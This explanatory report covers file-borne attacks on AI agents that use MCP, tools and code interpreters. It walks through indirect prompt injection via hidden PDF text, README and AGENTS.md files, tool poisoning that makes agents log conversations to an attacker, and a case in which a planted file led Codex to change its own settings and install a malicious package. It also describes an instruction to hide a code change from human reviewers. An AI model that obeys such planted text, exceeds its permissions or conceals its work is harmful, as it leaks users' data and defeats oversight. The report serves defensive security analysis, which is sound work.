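# File-borne risks to AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol, tools and code interpreters

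## How a file reaches an agent and its tools

A file-handling agent is a large language model that receives files and can call on other programs to act on them. Businesses use such agents to process invoices, screen job applications and review contracts, which means strangers supply much of what the agents open. A hostile file can exploit the software that opens it, as email attachments have long done. It can also contain text that changes what the model does next, and the model may have access to a mailbox and a disk and be able to run code when it reads that text. This access has become much easier to set up since November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google have since adopted it.

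### The parts of an agent

A language model takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The context window is the longest sequence the model can take in at once. It has to hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the text of any files. Anthropic warns developers in *PDF support* that a PDF with many pages of small type or complex tables can fill the window before reaching the page limit.

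A model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by describing tools to it, which are operations such as sending an email or reading a file, along with the inputs each one needs. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. An ordinary program carries out the request; as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, "The model never runs anything on its own." The program then sends the model the original messages, the tool call and the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls. Because each round resends the earlier messages and results, text from a file that entered the conversation in the second round is normally still there when the model chooses an action in the sixth.

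Some tools run on the model provider's servers, as web search and code execution do at Anthropic. The developer's application is usually notified of these calls only after they have finished, so it cannot inspect them before they run.

A code interpreter is a tool that runs code the model has written, usually in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, credentials and network addresses the code can reach. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the sandbox is a virtual machine that runs Python. If the code fails, the model can rewrite it and try again until it works. OpenAI automatically copies every file in the model's input into that machine. The accepted formats include PDFs, spreadsheets, ZIP archives and shell scripts.

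### Hosts, clients and servers

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer who wanted to connect five applications to ten data sources might have needed fifty separate connectors. MCP replaces them with one common interface and three roles: host, server and client. The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools and data. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. A server can run on a remote machine or on the user's own. The filesystem server, for example, runs locally and works with files on the user's disk.

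A server can offer tools, which perform actions, and resources, which are data, such as files, that the client can fetch by address. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list and shows it to the model. Tools are "model-controlled" under the Model Context Protocol specification, so the model can choose and invoke them based on the conversation. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but a host can conform without providing that option.

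According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture documentation, which reflects the protocol's July 2026 revision, the host keeps the full conversation and enforces the security boundaries, while each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into the others. The model is not isolated in this way, because its context window holds both the text that a filesystem server returns and the sending tool that an email server offers. An attacker can therefore use a hostile document to reach the email server without breaking into it, provided the model reads the document and then writes a call to that server.

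### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails a company a PDF invoice. Someone in accounts has asked the agent to file the day's invoices, check the arithmetic and tell the manager which ones are ready to pay. The agent has a Python interpreter, a filesystem server and an email server, which here means a program that offers mailbox tools over MCP.

1. The agent calls the email server to fetch the message. The server decodes the attachment back into bytes, and it takes the file's name and declared type, the format that the file claims to have, from the message. The supplier chose both.
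2. The filesystem server writes the bytes to a folder. It copies them without interpreting them, so a file with a false name or type passes through this step unchanged.
3. A PDF parser opens the stored file. It works through the pages, fonts and drawing commands and produces plain text. Here software interprets the bytes for the first time.
4. The host places that text in the context window, and the model reads it to find the supplier, the line items, the total and the bank account. This is an interpretation too, though of words this time.
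5. The model writes a few lines of Python to add up the line items. If the code contains numbers that the model copied out, the interpreter never touches the invoice. If the code opens the PDF itself, another parser interprets the bytes, and it may be a different one from the parser in step 3.
6. The model calls the filesystem server to move the invoice to a folder of approved payments, and the email server to send the manager a summary. Neither server examines the invoice at this point. Both act on inputs that the model wrote after reading it.

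In many products, the model provider runs the parser in step 3, so the developer does not choose it. Anthropic converts each page of a PDF into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside. According to *File inputs*, OpenAI does the same for models that can process images, but Word and PowerPoint files reach the model as text only. In its Claude apps, Anthropic gives the model both text and visual elements for PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text for longer ones.

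### Two interpretations of one file

Software parses the invoice's bytes, and a model reads its text. Either step can go wrong even when the other works perfectly.

A parser reads a file by following the rules of its format. If the parser has a bug, a malformed file may crash it or take it over before the model receives any text. Even a parser that works correctly can pass on text that nobody can see on the page. PDF makes this possible because it has separate mechanisms for drawing characters and for recovering their text for search, copying and accessibility. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard does not require the drawn characters and the recovered text to match. Users do not ordinarily see the text that the parser passes on.

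Liu and Ming built PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between page and text and sent them to seven commercial model services, using the models available in March 2026. Every service gave answers based on the version a human reader would not see for at least 12 of the 25 kinds, and the worst did so for 21. Liu and Ming counted a mismatch as successful if it worked in at least one attempt in ten. This is a lenient standard, but most of the mismatches that worked at all worked at least eight times in ten. In 1,260 control trials without the mismatches, the false answers disappeared. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the seven, so supplying a picture of the page along with the text apparently does not determine which of the two the model relies on. The parsing software mattered more than the choice of model, because the same model could receive different text from the same PDF depending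 on which service handled the file.

The planted text in these trials contained false facts and wrong answers, but no commands. A similar invoice could show the manager one bank account and give the model another, even though the parser followed its rules and the model summarised its input accurately.

The model's reading of a file is harder to check than the parser's output. A parser usually has a specification to check its output against, but no comparable rule defines what a model should do when it reads a given sentence. Even a clearly visible sentence that the parser extracts correctly may divert the model from its task.

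### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone puts text into content that an agent will read, and the model follows that text as if it were the user's instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it.

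In the direct form of the attack, the user types the hostile instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in the indirect form: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source with no authority to direct the agent. The attacker does not need access to the channel between user and agent. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an innocent user can trigger the attack by asking the agent to fetch the wrong document.

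Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces the problem of mixing data with commands back to the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. Moving the control signals to a separate channel fixed this. Schneier groups prompt injection with that trick and with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data.

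David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it dangerous, because it suggests that the fix for databases has an equivalent for language models. With a parameterised query, the developer sets the command in advance, and the database engine never executes what arrives in the data field. A language model has no separate data field. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the invoice all become tokens in one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can label parts of that sequence. Anthropic's interface, for instance, marks a tool's output as a tool result, although the result travels inside a message with the user role. Developers can also train models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. These measures make a model more likely to treat the invoice only as something to read, but this is a learned tendency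 that no separate mechanism enforces.

This argument is about guarantees and includes no failure rate for any particular model. Even a well-trained model that ignores nearly every injected instruction can't be guaranteed to ignore one in the next file. David C concludes that designers should think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. An attacker who tricks the model may be able to do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow, which for the accounts agent means moving files, running code and sending mail from the company's address.

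### What the attacker controls

The attacker, who is the supplier or someone posing as the supplier, controls every byte of the file, including its visible and hidden text, as well as its name and declared type. The attacker does not control what the employee asks the agent to do, the developer's standing instructions, the choice of parser, or the host and the tools it connects. Liu and Ming assume much the same limits in their tests, and external invoices are among the cases they consider.

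These limits give only partial protection, because anyone who sends an invoice to an accounts department can guess roughly what the agent will do with it. It is harder to guess which tools the agent has. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls in the logs may give early warning. The defender's more lasting advantage is that the host still decides which calls to carry out after the model has read the file.

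### How a classifier can be wrong

A host can also classify each file before the agent acts on it, for instance as clean or as containing hidden instructions. Such a classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a clean file that it flags, and a false negative is a bad file that it lets through. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested a detector for hidden instructions on 2,919 PDFs, with these results:

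| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (973 files) | 971 | 2 |
| Clean (1,946 files) | 78 | 1,868 |

Three rates, which Google defines for developers in the usual way, describe this outcome:

- Recall is the share of bad files that the detector finds: 971 / (971 + 2), or 99.8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are bad: 971 / (971 + 78), or 92.6%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean files that it flags by mistake: 78 / (78 + 1,868), or 4.0%.

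Developers can change the score at which the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Precision also depends on how common bad files are. They made up a third of the files in this test, but an accounts department would presumably see far fewer. Suppose that 10 invoices in 10,000 carry hidden instructions and that the detector keeps the same recall and false-positive rate. That assumption is generous, because Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated all their PDFs artificially. The detector would catch practically all 10 but also flag about 400 of the 9,990 clean invoices. Precision would fall from 92.6% to about 2.4%, and someone in accounts would have to clear some 40 good invoices for each bad one. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be misleading here, because the detector would score about 96%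 while a filter that passed every invoice unexamined would score 99.9%.

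## What MCP says about a file and what it leaves unverified

Before running any detector, a host can look at the information that arrived with a file. For files from an MCP server, the protocol's specification determines what that information can include. Several fields in the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, look useful for deciding how to treat a file, but the server fills in all of them, and the protocol has no step for checking them against the file's bytes.

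### Reading a file as a resource

Suppose the filesystem server has stored the supplier's invoice and offers it as a resource. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the part of the specification that covers such data, the client can ask for a list of resources (`resources/list`) and then read one by giving its address (`resources/read`). The read request contains that address and some required metadata about the client and the protocol version. Between them, the list and the reply to the read request can describe the invoice with these fields:

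| Field | Where it appears | What the server supplies |
|---|---|---|
| `uri` | List and reply | The address of the resource |
| `mimeType` (optional) | List and reply | A format label, such as `application/pdf` |
| `text` or `blob` | Reply | The contents, either as text or in base64, which writes binary data in ordinary characters |
| `size` (optional) | List | The length in bytes |
| `audience` (optional) | Annotations | `user`, `assistant` or both |
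| `priority` (optional) | Annotations | A number from 0 to 1 |
| `lastModified` (optional) | Annotations | A date and time |

The address does not identify the invoice's author. A `file://` address does not have to match a location on a real disk. With an `https://` address, the client may fetch the file directly from the web, bypassing any checks the server would have made. One read can also return several files, for example when the address refers to a directory, so a person who approves one address may be approving more than one file.

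A host would most naturally use the MIME type to choose a parser. The specification does not prescribe how a server determines that type. One server might examine the file's bytes, while another might copy the type from the file name or the email, where the supplier chose it. The reply looks the same in both cases, so the field is only a declared type, even when the company runs the server itself. Adobe's *Read handlers and MIME types*, a guide for users of MCP servers, tells them to expect accurate types and explains that an agent can use the type to decide whether to parse a file as JSON or apply a specialised PDF tool. A false type would misdirect those decisions.

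A host could use the stated size to refuse a very large file before reading it, but would have to count the bytes it received to check that size. MCP describes the annotations as hints about how to use or display a resource. Clients can use `audience` to filter resources and `priority` to decide which ones to put in the context window. If a server wrongly marked the invoice as meant only for the assistant, a host that filtered on `audience` might give the model a document that it never showed the user. Even an accurate `lastModified` is ambiguous, because MCP's draft schema gives the time when someone attached a resource as one example of what it can record. A file last edited in March but attached in October may therefore have the October date.

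None of these fields records where the file originally came from or how far to trust it. An invoice from a stranger and a spreadsheet from the finance director can arrive with the same kinds of address, type and date. Servers should also put their own name and version in each result, but *mcp types*, the reference documentation for the protocol's Python toolkit, calls this identity "self-reported and unverified" and restricts its use to display, logging and debugging. Even if the name were verified, it would identify the program that delivered the invoice, not the person who wrote it.

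### Files inside tool results

The host decides how resources enter the conversation. A model can also obtain a file's contents by calling a tool, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the result to take several forms:

- Text arrives as a plain string without a MIME type. Text that a server extracted from a PDF therefore looks the same as text that the server wrote itself.
- Images and audio arrive in base64 with a MIME type, which the server again supplies.
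- A resource link gives an address, from which the client can fetch the contents later. The linked resource need not appear in the server's list, so a host that reviewed the list in advance may still meet new addresses.
- An embedded resource places the file's contents directly in the result, with the same kinds of field as a resource read.

All four can have the annotations described above, but none has a standard field for origin. A tool can also return structured data, such as a JSON object with separate entries for the supplier and the total. If the tool has a published output schema, the server must follow it and the client should check the data against it. Such a check could confirm that an account number contains only digits, but not whose account it is.

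The specification recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model, because it can often correct its inputs and try again. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack that exploits this. A malicious tool returns a fake error message with instructions for the model to perform some other action before the tool will work.

### The duties of servers and hosts

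The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Servers that offer resources must validate every address. When they serve files, they must also sanitise the paths to prevent directory traversal, in which a path leads outside the folder the server is meant to stay in. The specification only recommends access controls for sensitive resources. Servers that offer tools must also validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool and sanitise its outputs.

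Sanitising has a fairly clear meaning for a file path but not for text that a language model will read, and the specification does not define it for such text. A server could strip control characters from the invoice and leave a hostile sentence in plain English intact. It could still meet every requirement about addresses and paths, because the invoice is in the right folder under a valid name.

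Clients have fewer obligations. MCP recommends that they ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before passing them to the model and keep a log. Each of these could stop an attack that begins in a file, but none is required, and neither is letting the user refuse a tool call. One of the few security requirements is that clients must treat a tool's annotations, such as a label marking it as read-only, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host has to decide which servers to trust.

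### What changed in July 2026

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the July revision lists roots and sampling as deprecated. Clients use roots to tell a server which directories are relevant, and sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. Both still work, but new implementations should not add them. The protocol's policy sets a deprecation period of at least twelve months, so hosts may support them until July 2027 or later.

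The maintainers suggest that developers replace roots by passing directories or files as tool inputs, as resource addresses, or in the server's configuration. These options are not equally safe against a hostile file. An administrator who uses the server's configuration names the invoice folder before any invoice arrives. If the folder is a tool input, the model names it, possibly after reading an invoice whose text could influence its choice. Only the server's own path checks and access controls would then limit which folders the tool could reach.

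The revision also removed sessions, which had let a server connect one request with the next. A server that needs to remember something between calls can now return a handle, a string that the model includes in later tool calls. For example, an upload tool might store the invoice and return a handle, which the model would then pass to a parsing tool. The protocol does not treat handles specially. Its non-binding guidance describes a handle as "an ordinary string" and makes the model responsible for passing it to later calls.

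That guidance recommends that a server check on every call whether the caller is authorised to use the handle. Servers without authentication have to rely on the handle being secret, so they should make it hard to guess and let it expire. These measures stop outsiders but are less useful against an injected instruction, because the agent is normally authorised to use the handle of every file it has opened. If an instruction in the invoice causes the model to use the handle of a confidential contract instead, the server receives a valid request from an authorised client.

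### Tool poisoning

Besides files, an attacker can use the tool descriptions that the host shows to the model. In tool poisoning, the attacker runs a server and puts malicious instructions in its tool descriptions. Somebody first has to connect that server to the agent, but this may not be difficult. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) looked at 127 guides to installing MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

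A poisoned tool description can work even if the model never calls that tool. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a file. The description of an unrelated tool leads the model to call the filesystem server's legitimate writing tool instead and alter the user's private login key. A monitor that checked only for calls to the malicious server would miss the attack.

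Li and colleagues automated the writing of such descriptions. One model proposed wordings, another checked whether they looked malicious, and a third tested whether they diverted an agent. After up to three rounds of this, they tried the results on 548 cases built from real MCP servers. Success ranged from 7.4% to 84.2% across 12 agent settings, with the highest figure on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model long since superseded. In eight of the settings, the automated descriptions beat handwritten ones by more than ten percentage points. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, raised success against it from 28.8% to 69.9%. They ran each setting only once and excluded invalid responses from the calculation.

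In another form of poisoning, the agent finishes its work and then records what it did. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, placed a description on an attacker's server with instructions for the model to record the conversation with a logging tool before replying to the user. The log was meant to include the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's answer. They tested four models with five servers on 555 requests. In two of the 20 combinations, the model could not produce valid tool calls. In the other 18, the extra call followed the legitimate work in 62.6% to 100% of runs, and on average between 77% and 96% of the logged fields were accurate. The task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of those 18 combinations, so a user who checked only the answer would usually have had no reason to suspect anything.

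Defences helped little in the one configuration where Hu and colleagues compared them, GPT-4o with a GitHub server. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time without a defence and between 55.4% and 60.5% with each of three defences. A separate instruction detector flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions, but also 136 of 159 harmless ones. Ordinary descriptions contain instructions too, because they tell the model when and how to use a tool. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in two commercial products, Cursor and Claude Desktop, in one configuration each. The attack depends on a host that shows the model the attacker's description and allows the logging call without separate approval. Hu and colleagues recommend that the host authorise such secondary calls separately, but they did not test this.

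Tool poisoning can combine with an uploaded file in at least two ways. In one, the attacker wants the file itself. If the last legitimate call read a confidential contract, the logging tool would collect a server response containing the contract's text, even though the contract itself was harmless. Some of the GitHub requests came close to this by asking the agent to summarise a project's introductory file or retrieve pieces of code.

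An attacker who has already placed a tool in the agent's list can also exploit it through a hostile file. The attacker knows the tool's name and can mention it in the invoice. Li et al. and Hu et al. used ordinary user requests, so their success rates do not measure attacks that combine a hostile file with a planted tool.

### Whether MCP makes attacks easier

Indirect prompt injection existed before MCP, and an attack that succeeds through an MCP server might succeed just as well without one. Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure the difference. They adapted 710 attack scenarios from two existing test suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote another 137 specifically for MCP. They ran these against five servers, including ones for files and databases, and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools to the same models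 directly, keeping the hostile text and the prompting the same. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Direct connection | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The abstract reports an increase of 23–41%, which does not match these figures. Success rates rose by 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points for the three attacks that can be compared, and the overall rate doubled. The smallest increase was for instructions in a resource, the case closest to a hostile invoice.

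Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to the protocol's architecture, particularly because the context window mixes the outputs of all servers without recording their source. This does not seem to fully explain why the same hostile text works so much better through MCP, since a directly connected tool also returns its text to the same context window, usually with no more information about who wrote it. The experiment gives a reason to investigate the effect, but another team would need to reproduce the doubling, preferably with current models, before anyone relied on it.

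Some of the mechanisms analyzed have also changed since the study. Maloyan and Namiot studied a specification that they date to December 2024. The sampling result, the highest in the table, applies only to hosts that still support sampling, which is now deprecated. They also criticized the opening handshake because servers declared their own capabilities without proof. The July 2026 revision removed that handshake, but the criticism still applies because servers still describe their own capabilities, now in response to a different request.

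Maloyan and Namiot also built an extension to the protocol, AttestMCP, which adds server certificates, authenticates each message and asks the user before data moves from one server to another. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for instructions in a resource from 47.8% to 18.4%. These results assume that users read every permission request carefully, but Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people who see many requests may start approving them out of habit.

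Other tests suggest that the product around the protocol greatly affects whether an attack succeeds. In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran 17 kinds of attack 15 times each on three MCP hosts. Their prompt-injection attack never succeeded on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5 and always succeeded on Cursor with its default settings. The hosts used different models, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the application's safeguards from that of the model's resistance. The 15 failures on Claude Desktop also do not establish immunity, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 18% (at 95% confidence). Yang and colleagues class this attack as a failure to handle a hostile prompt, so the figures are not success rates for attacks through uploaded files. Attacks on the protocol and on the host worked on all three products, and the two added protections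 they tested had an average success rate below 30%.

### The NSA's criticism and the maintainers' position

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on the security of sensitive government systems, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The report argues that adoption of the protocol has outpaced its security model. It describes the design as flexible and underspecified, compares it to early web protocols, and says the resulting security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

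Several of the specific complaints apply to files. The protocol does not provide for exchanging permissions based on a user's role, which makes it hard to verify that a task stays within its proper limits. It relies on an encrypted connection and cannot check the integrity of individual messages. A server the user has already approved can often change what it does without asking again. The NSA cites a demonstration with WhatsApp in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's messages.

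The assessment predates the July revision, which made some of it out of date. The NSA worried about attackers hijacking sessions, but the protocol no longer has sessions of its own. The NSA also objected that servers could send requests to clients. Servers can still request further information, but now only in reply to a client's request. None of the changes that the maintainers list for July adds signatures to messages or information about origin to files.

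The NSA quotes the MCP maintainers' documentation as stating that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* identifies the principles as consent, privacy and tool safety, and reports that the specification leaves their implementation to hosts, clients and servers. The maintainers want developers to be free to design their own interfaces, so the protocol does not prescribe how a host should present tools or resources to its users.

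This position is persuasive for some protections, such as confirmation windows. MCP governs the messages between a client and a server, but a confirmation window appears inside the host, and no message format can guarantee that the window exists or that anyone reads it. The position is less persuasive for information about a file, because the protocol already has fields for a file's type, size and date and could have one for its source. AttestMCP shows that servers can at least sign what they send.

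Even so, a new field would have the same weakness as the MIME type, because the server would fill it in and might be wrong. A signature would prove that the company's filesystem server had delivered the invoice, but not that the supplier's text was safe to follow. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded against AttestMCP to hostile content that a legitimate server had retrieved, and they do not think a protocol can solve that problem. In the accounts example, the email server at least has the message's claimed sender address. The filesystem server that later returns the saved copy probably has only a name and some bytes, so the host would have to keep its own record that the invoice came from outside the company.

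## How text inside a file becomes an instruction to the agent

An invoice might contain the sentence "please send this month's statements to our auditor", which could be ordinary business correspondence or an attacker's instruction to the agent. Unless the host has recorded where the invoice came from, the model has little besides the wording to distinguish the two. The sentence can do harm only if it remains after text extraction, enters the context window, changes what the model does next and leads to a tool call that the host carries out.

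### From a sentence to a tool call

The extracted text becomes tokens. If the host also supplies a picture of the page, an image encoder typically divides it into small squares and converts each one into numbers that go into the same sequence as the text tokens. The sentence can therefore reach the model as characters, as a picture of characters, or both.

The host then places the result in the context window beside the employee's request, where no mechanism separates data from commands. Many documents contain instructions the model should follow, so telling it to ignore them all would not solve this. A user who asks an agent to set up a software project wants it to follow the installation steps, and someone in accounts wants it to notice that the payer should quote a reference number. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and an attacker can word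 one so that it seems to.

If the model acts on the sentence, it writes a tool call, perhaps to the email server, with an address and an attachment. The host receives a call that specifies what to send and to whom, but not which text prompted it. The call has the same structure as the one that sends the manager the daily summary. The attack can still fail at this point if the agent has no email tool, the host restricts the recipients, or a person refuses the call.

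Researchers count success at different points along this path, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Liu and Ming tested mismatched PDFs and counted false answers, which only required the planted text to reach the model and influence its reply. In a test that counts stolen data, the model must also act and the host must allow the action.

### What the model receives and a person does not see

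The mismatches that Liu and Ming built into PDFs belong to a wider group of ways to give the model content that a person does not see. Each kind depends on a particular step:

| Kind | What a person sees | The step that passes it to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text, such as white letters on a white page | An apparently blank area | The extractor collects characters without checking their colour, size or visibility |
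| Off-page text | Nothing, because it lies outside the displayed area | The extractor reads all the drawing commands, including those beyond the page's edge |
| Metadata, such as a title or an image description | Nothing, unless they open the file's properties | A parser or server adds these fields to the text it returns |
| Comments, speaker notes and hidden cells | Nothing, or a small marker | A converter merges them into the main text |
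| Remapped fonts | One set of letters | The extractor looks up each character in a table inside the file and ignores its drawn shape |
| Images that change when resized | An ordinary picture | Software shrinks the image before the model receives it |

Resized images differ from the other cases because the hidden text becomes readable only when the host's own software shrinks the image. Services often shrink large pictures to a size the model accepts. Reducing a picture to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel in place of every sixteen. The simplest method keeps one of the sixteen and discards the others, while more elaborate methods average several. An attacker who can predict which pixels will affect the result can set them so that words appear in the small version, while the remaining pixels keep the full-size picture looking normal. The attack works only against the shrinking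 method and target size it was designed for. A host could reduce the risk by showing the user the same small image that it gives the model.

Giving the model an image of each page instead of the extracted text would remove metadata, off-page text and remapped fonts. The model might still be able to read faint or tiny letters that a person would overlook.

One product can also give the model different text from the same file, depending on how the file is loaded. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project's instruction file at the start of a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first removes most HTML comments, which are notes that a web page does not display. If the model later opens the file with its reading tool, it sees the comments. Programs that display the formatted file usually hide comments too, so a person could review the file and miss text that the model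 will read.

### Visible instructions that reviewers miss

Removing hidden text would not stop attacks that use visible text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test of one such attack. Researchers built a benchmark, ReadSecBench, by inserting malicious instructions into 500 README files, the introductory documents that accompany most software projects. The files came from open-source projects in five programming languages. The instructions were visible in the document but disguised as normal setup steps, such as synchronising files. An agent that followed them would send local files to an outside server.

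Agents running Claude, GPT and Gemini models then set up the projects from the altered documentation and leaked data in up to 85% of cases. Instructions phrased as direct commands worked about 84% of the time, and suggestions worked less often. The position of the instruction within the README made little difference. When the researchers moved it to a document two links away, it worked about 91% of the time, so the agents were no more cautious with a file that the user had never pointed them to.

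Fifteen people also reviewed three documents each for anything unusual, and none identified the malicious instructions. In just over half of the reviews, they flagged nothing unusual, and in another 40% they commented only on grammar or wording. The group was small, and people who had been warned about an attack might have done better. Still, having the host ask a user to approve a document before the agent reads it probably provides little protection.

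The 85% figure probably overstates the danger to the accounts agent. Someone who asks an agent to install software from a README has in effect told it to follow the README, so the attacker only has to add one more step. Users don't ask an agent to follow instructions in an invoice, so an instruction to upload files is more out of place there. Help Net Security gives no separate rates for the three families of models, so its coverage doesn't show whether any of them resists better than the others.

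### Files that agents load as instructions

A README affects an agent that happens to read it, but coding agents also search for files with particular names and load them as instructions without being asked. OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to record a project's conventions, such as which tests to run after a change.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex finds instruction files. Each time it starts, Codex takes the user's global file and then works down from the project's top folder to the current one, adding at most one file per folder. It joins the files in that order, so guidance from nearer the current folder comes later in the combined prompt and overrides earlier guidance. By default, Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB. If it cannot find a project's top folder,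 it checks only the current folder. Codex selects files by name and location, without establishing who wrote them.

Claude Code follows a similar procedure. According to Anthropic, it loads each CLAUDE.md in the working folder and the folders above it when a session starts. Recent versions use AGENTS.md if they find no CLAUDE.md there. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads later, once the model reads or edits another file in that subfolder. If Claude Code unpacked a supplier's archive inside its working folder and opened the invoice, it could also load a CLAUDE.md that the supplier had put in the archive. Users can exclude instruction files by path, and an administrator could do this for every folder that receives incoming documents.

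These files have more authority than an invoice because their purpose is to direct the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that Codex treats them as trusted context by design. Models also treat tool descriptions as trusted context, which makes tool poisoning possible, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) by Yang, Zheng and colleagues. A command in an invoice has to overcome whatever training the model has had to distrust commands in data, whereas the same command in AGENTS.md appears where the model normally finds legitimate ones.

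An instruction file can influence the model, but it does not by itself change what the host permits. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". For actions that must never happen, it recommends a hook, which is a program that runs before a tool call and can block it whatever the model has decided. If the agent can edit the host's settings, however, instructions in the file can lead the model to change them, and so change what the host permits.

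A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which gives the agent instructions for a particular task, and sometimes scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. Claude Code loads a skill when the user invokes it or when the model selects it as relevant. Someone who reviewed only SKILL.md would miss what any scripts do. Attackers have already begun to use skills, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*.

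An attacker who cannot edit an instruction file may be able to get another program to write one. NVIDIA's security team demonstrated this with a small project that depended on a malicious library the team had written. The library created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the summary for human reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, since a compromised library is already dangerous. NVIDIA accepts that the attacker could already run code. However, the instruction file also led the agent to hide the change from the people responsible for checking its work.

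Some coding agents ask the user to approve a folder before they apply the settings inside it. In Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, a project's configuration can change after that approval and still load without a new request. Mindgard, an AI security company, warns of this in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* and recommends tying trust to the content and asking again when executable configuration changes. Antunovic, in an article with the same title, reports that all three vendors closed the matter without a fix, and agrees with them that the behaviour is by design.

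### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security described an attack that depended on this kind of trust. The company's software, which monitors AI agents, had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The researchers traced the instruction to a Markdown file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

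The 13 KB file resembled routine engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented installing the package as part of setting up tools before starting the user's task. The length and dull tone helped, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. The file was also well within Codex's default size limit. A Downloads folder does not usually belong to a project, so Codex would have checked for instructions only in that folder, where the file was.

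Forever Security argues that Downloads is unusual because a website can save a file there without the user's approval and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems ask before they run a downloaded program, but a plain text file does not trigger that protection. The researchers built a demonstration web page that saved an AGENTS.md when the visitor clicked away. When the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked for approval (Marc David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). This shows that a website could have delivered the file in the customer's case, but not that one did.

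The attack also needs someone to start an agent in the folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, Codex began by editing its own settings, whatever task they gave it. It added an entry for an MCP server, supposedly for project tools, and the command in that entry installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in any folder would run the command again, even if the user deleted the AGENTS.md.

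It is less clear what the package would have done on the customer's machine. According to Marc David, `function-color` belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file started the installation through a macOS utility. By 26 October, npm listed only a security placeholder under the package's name.

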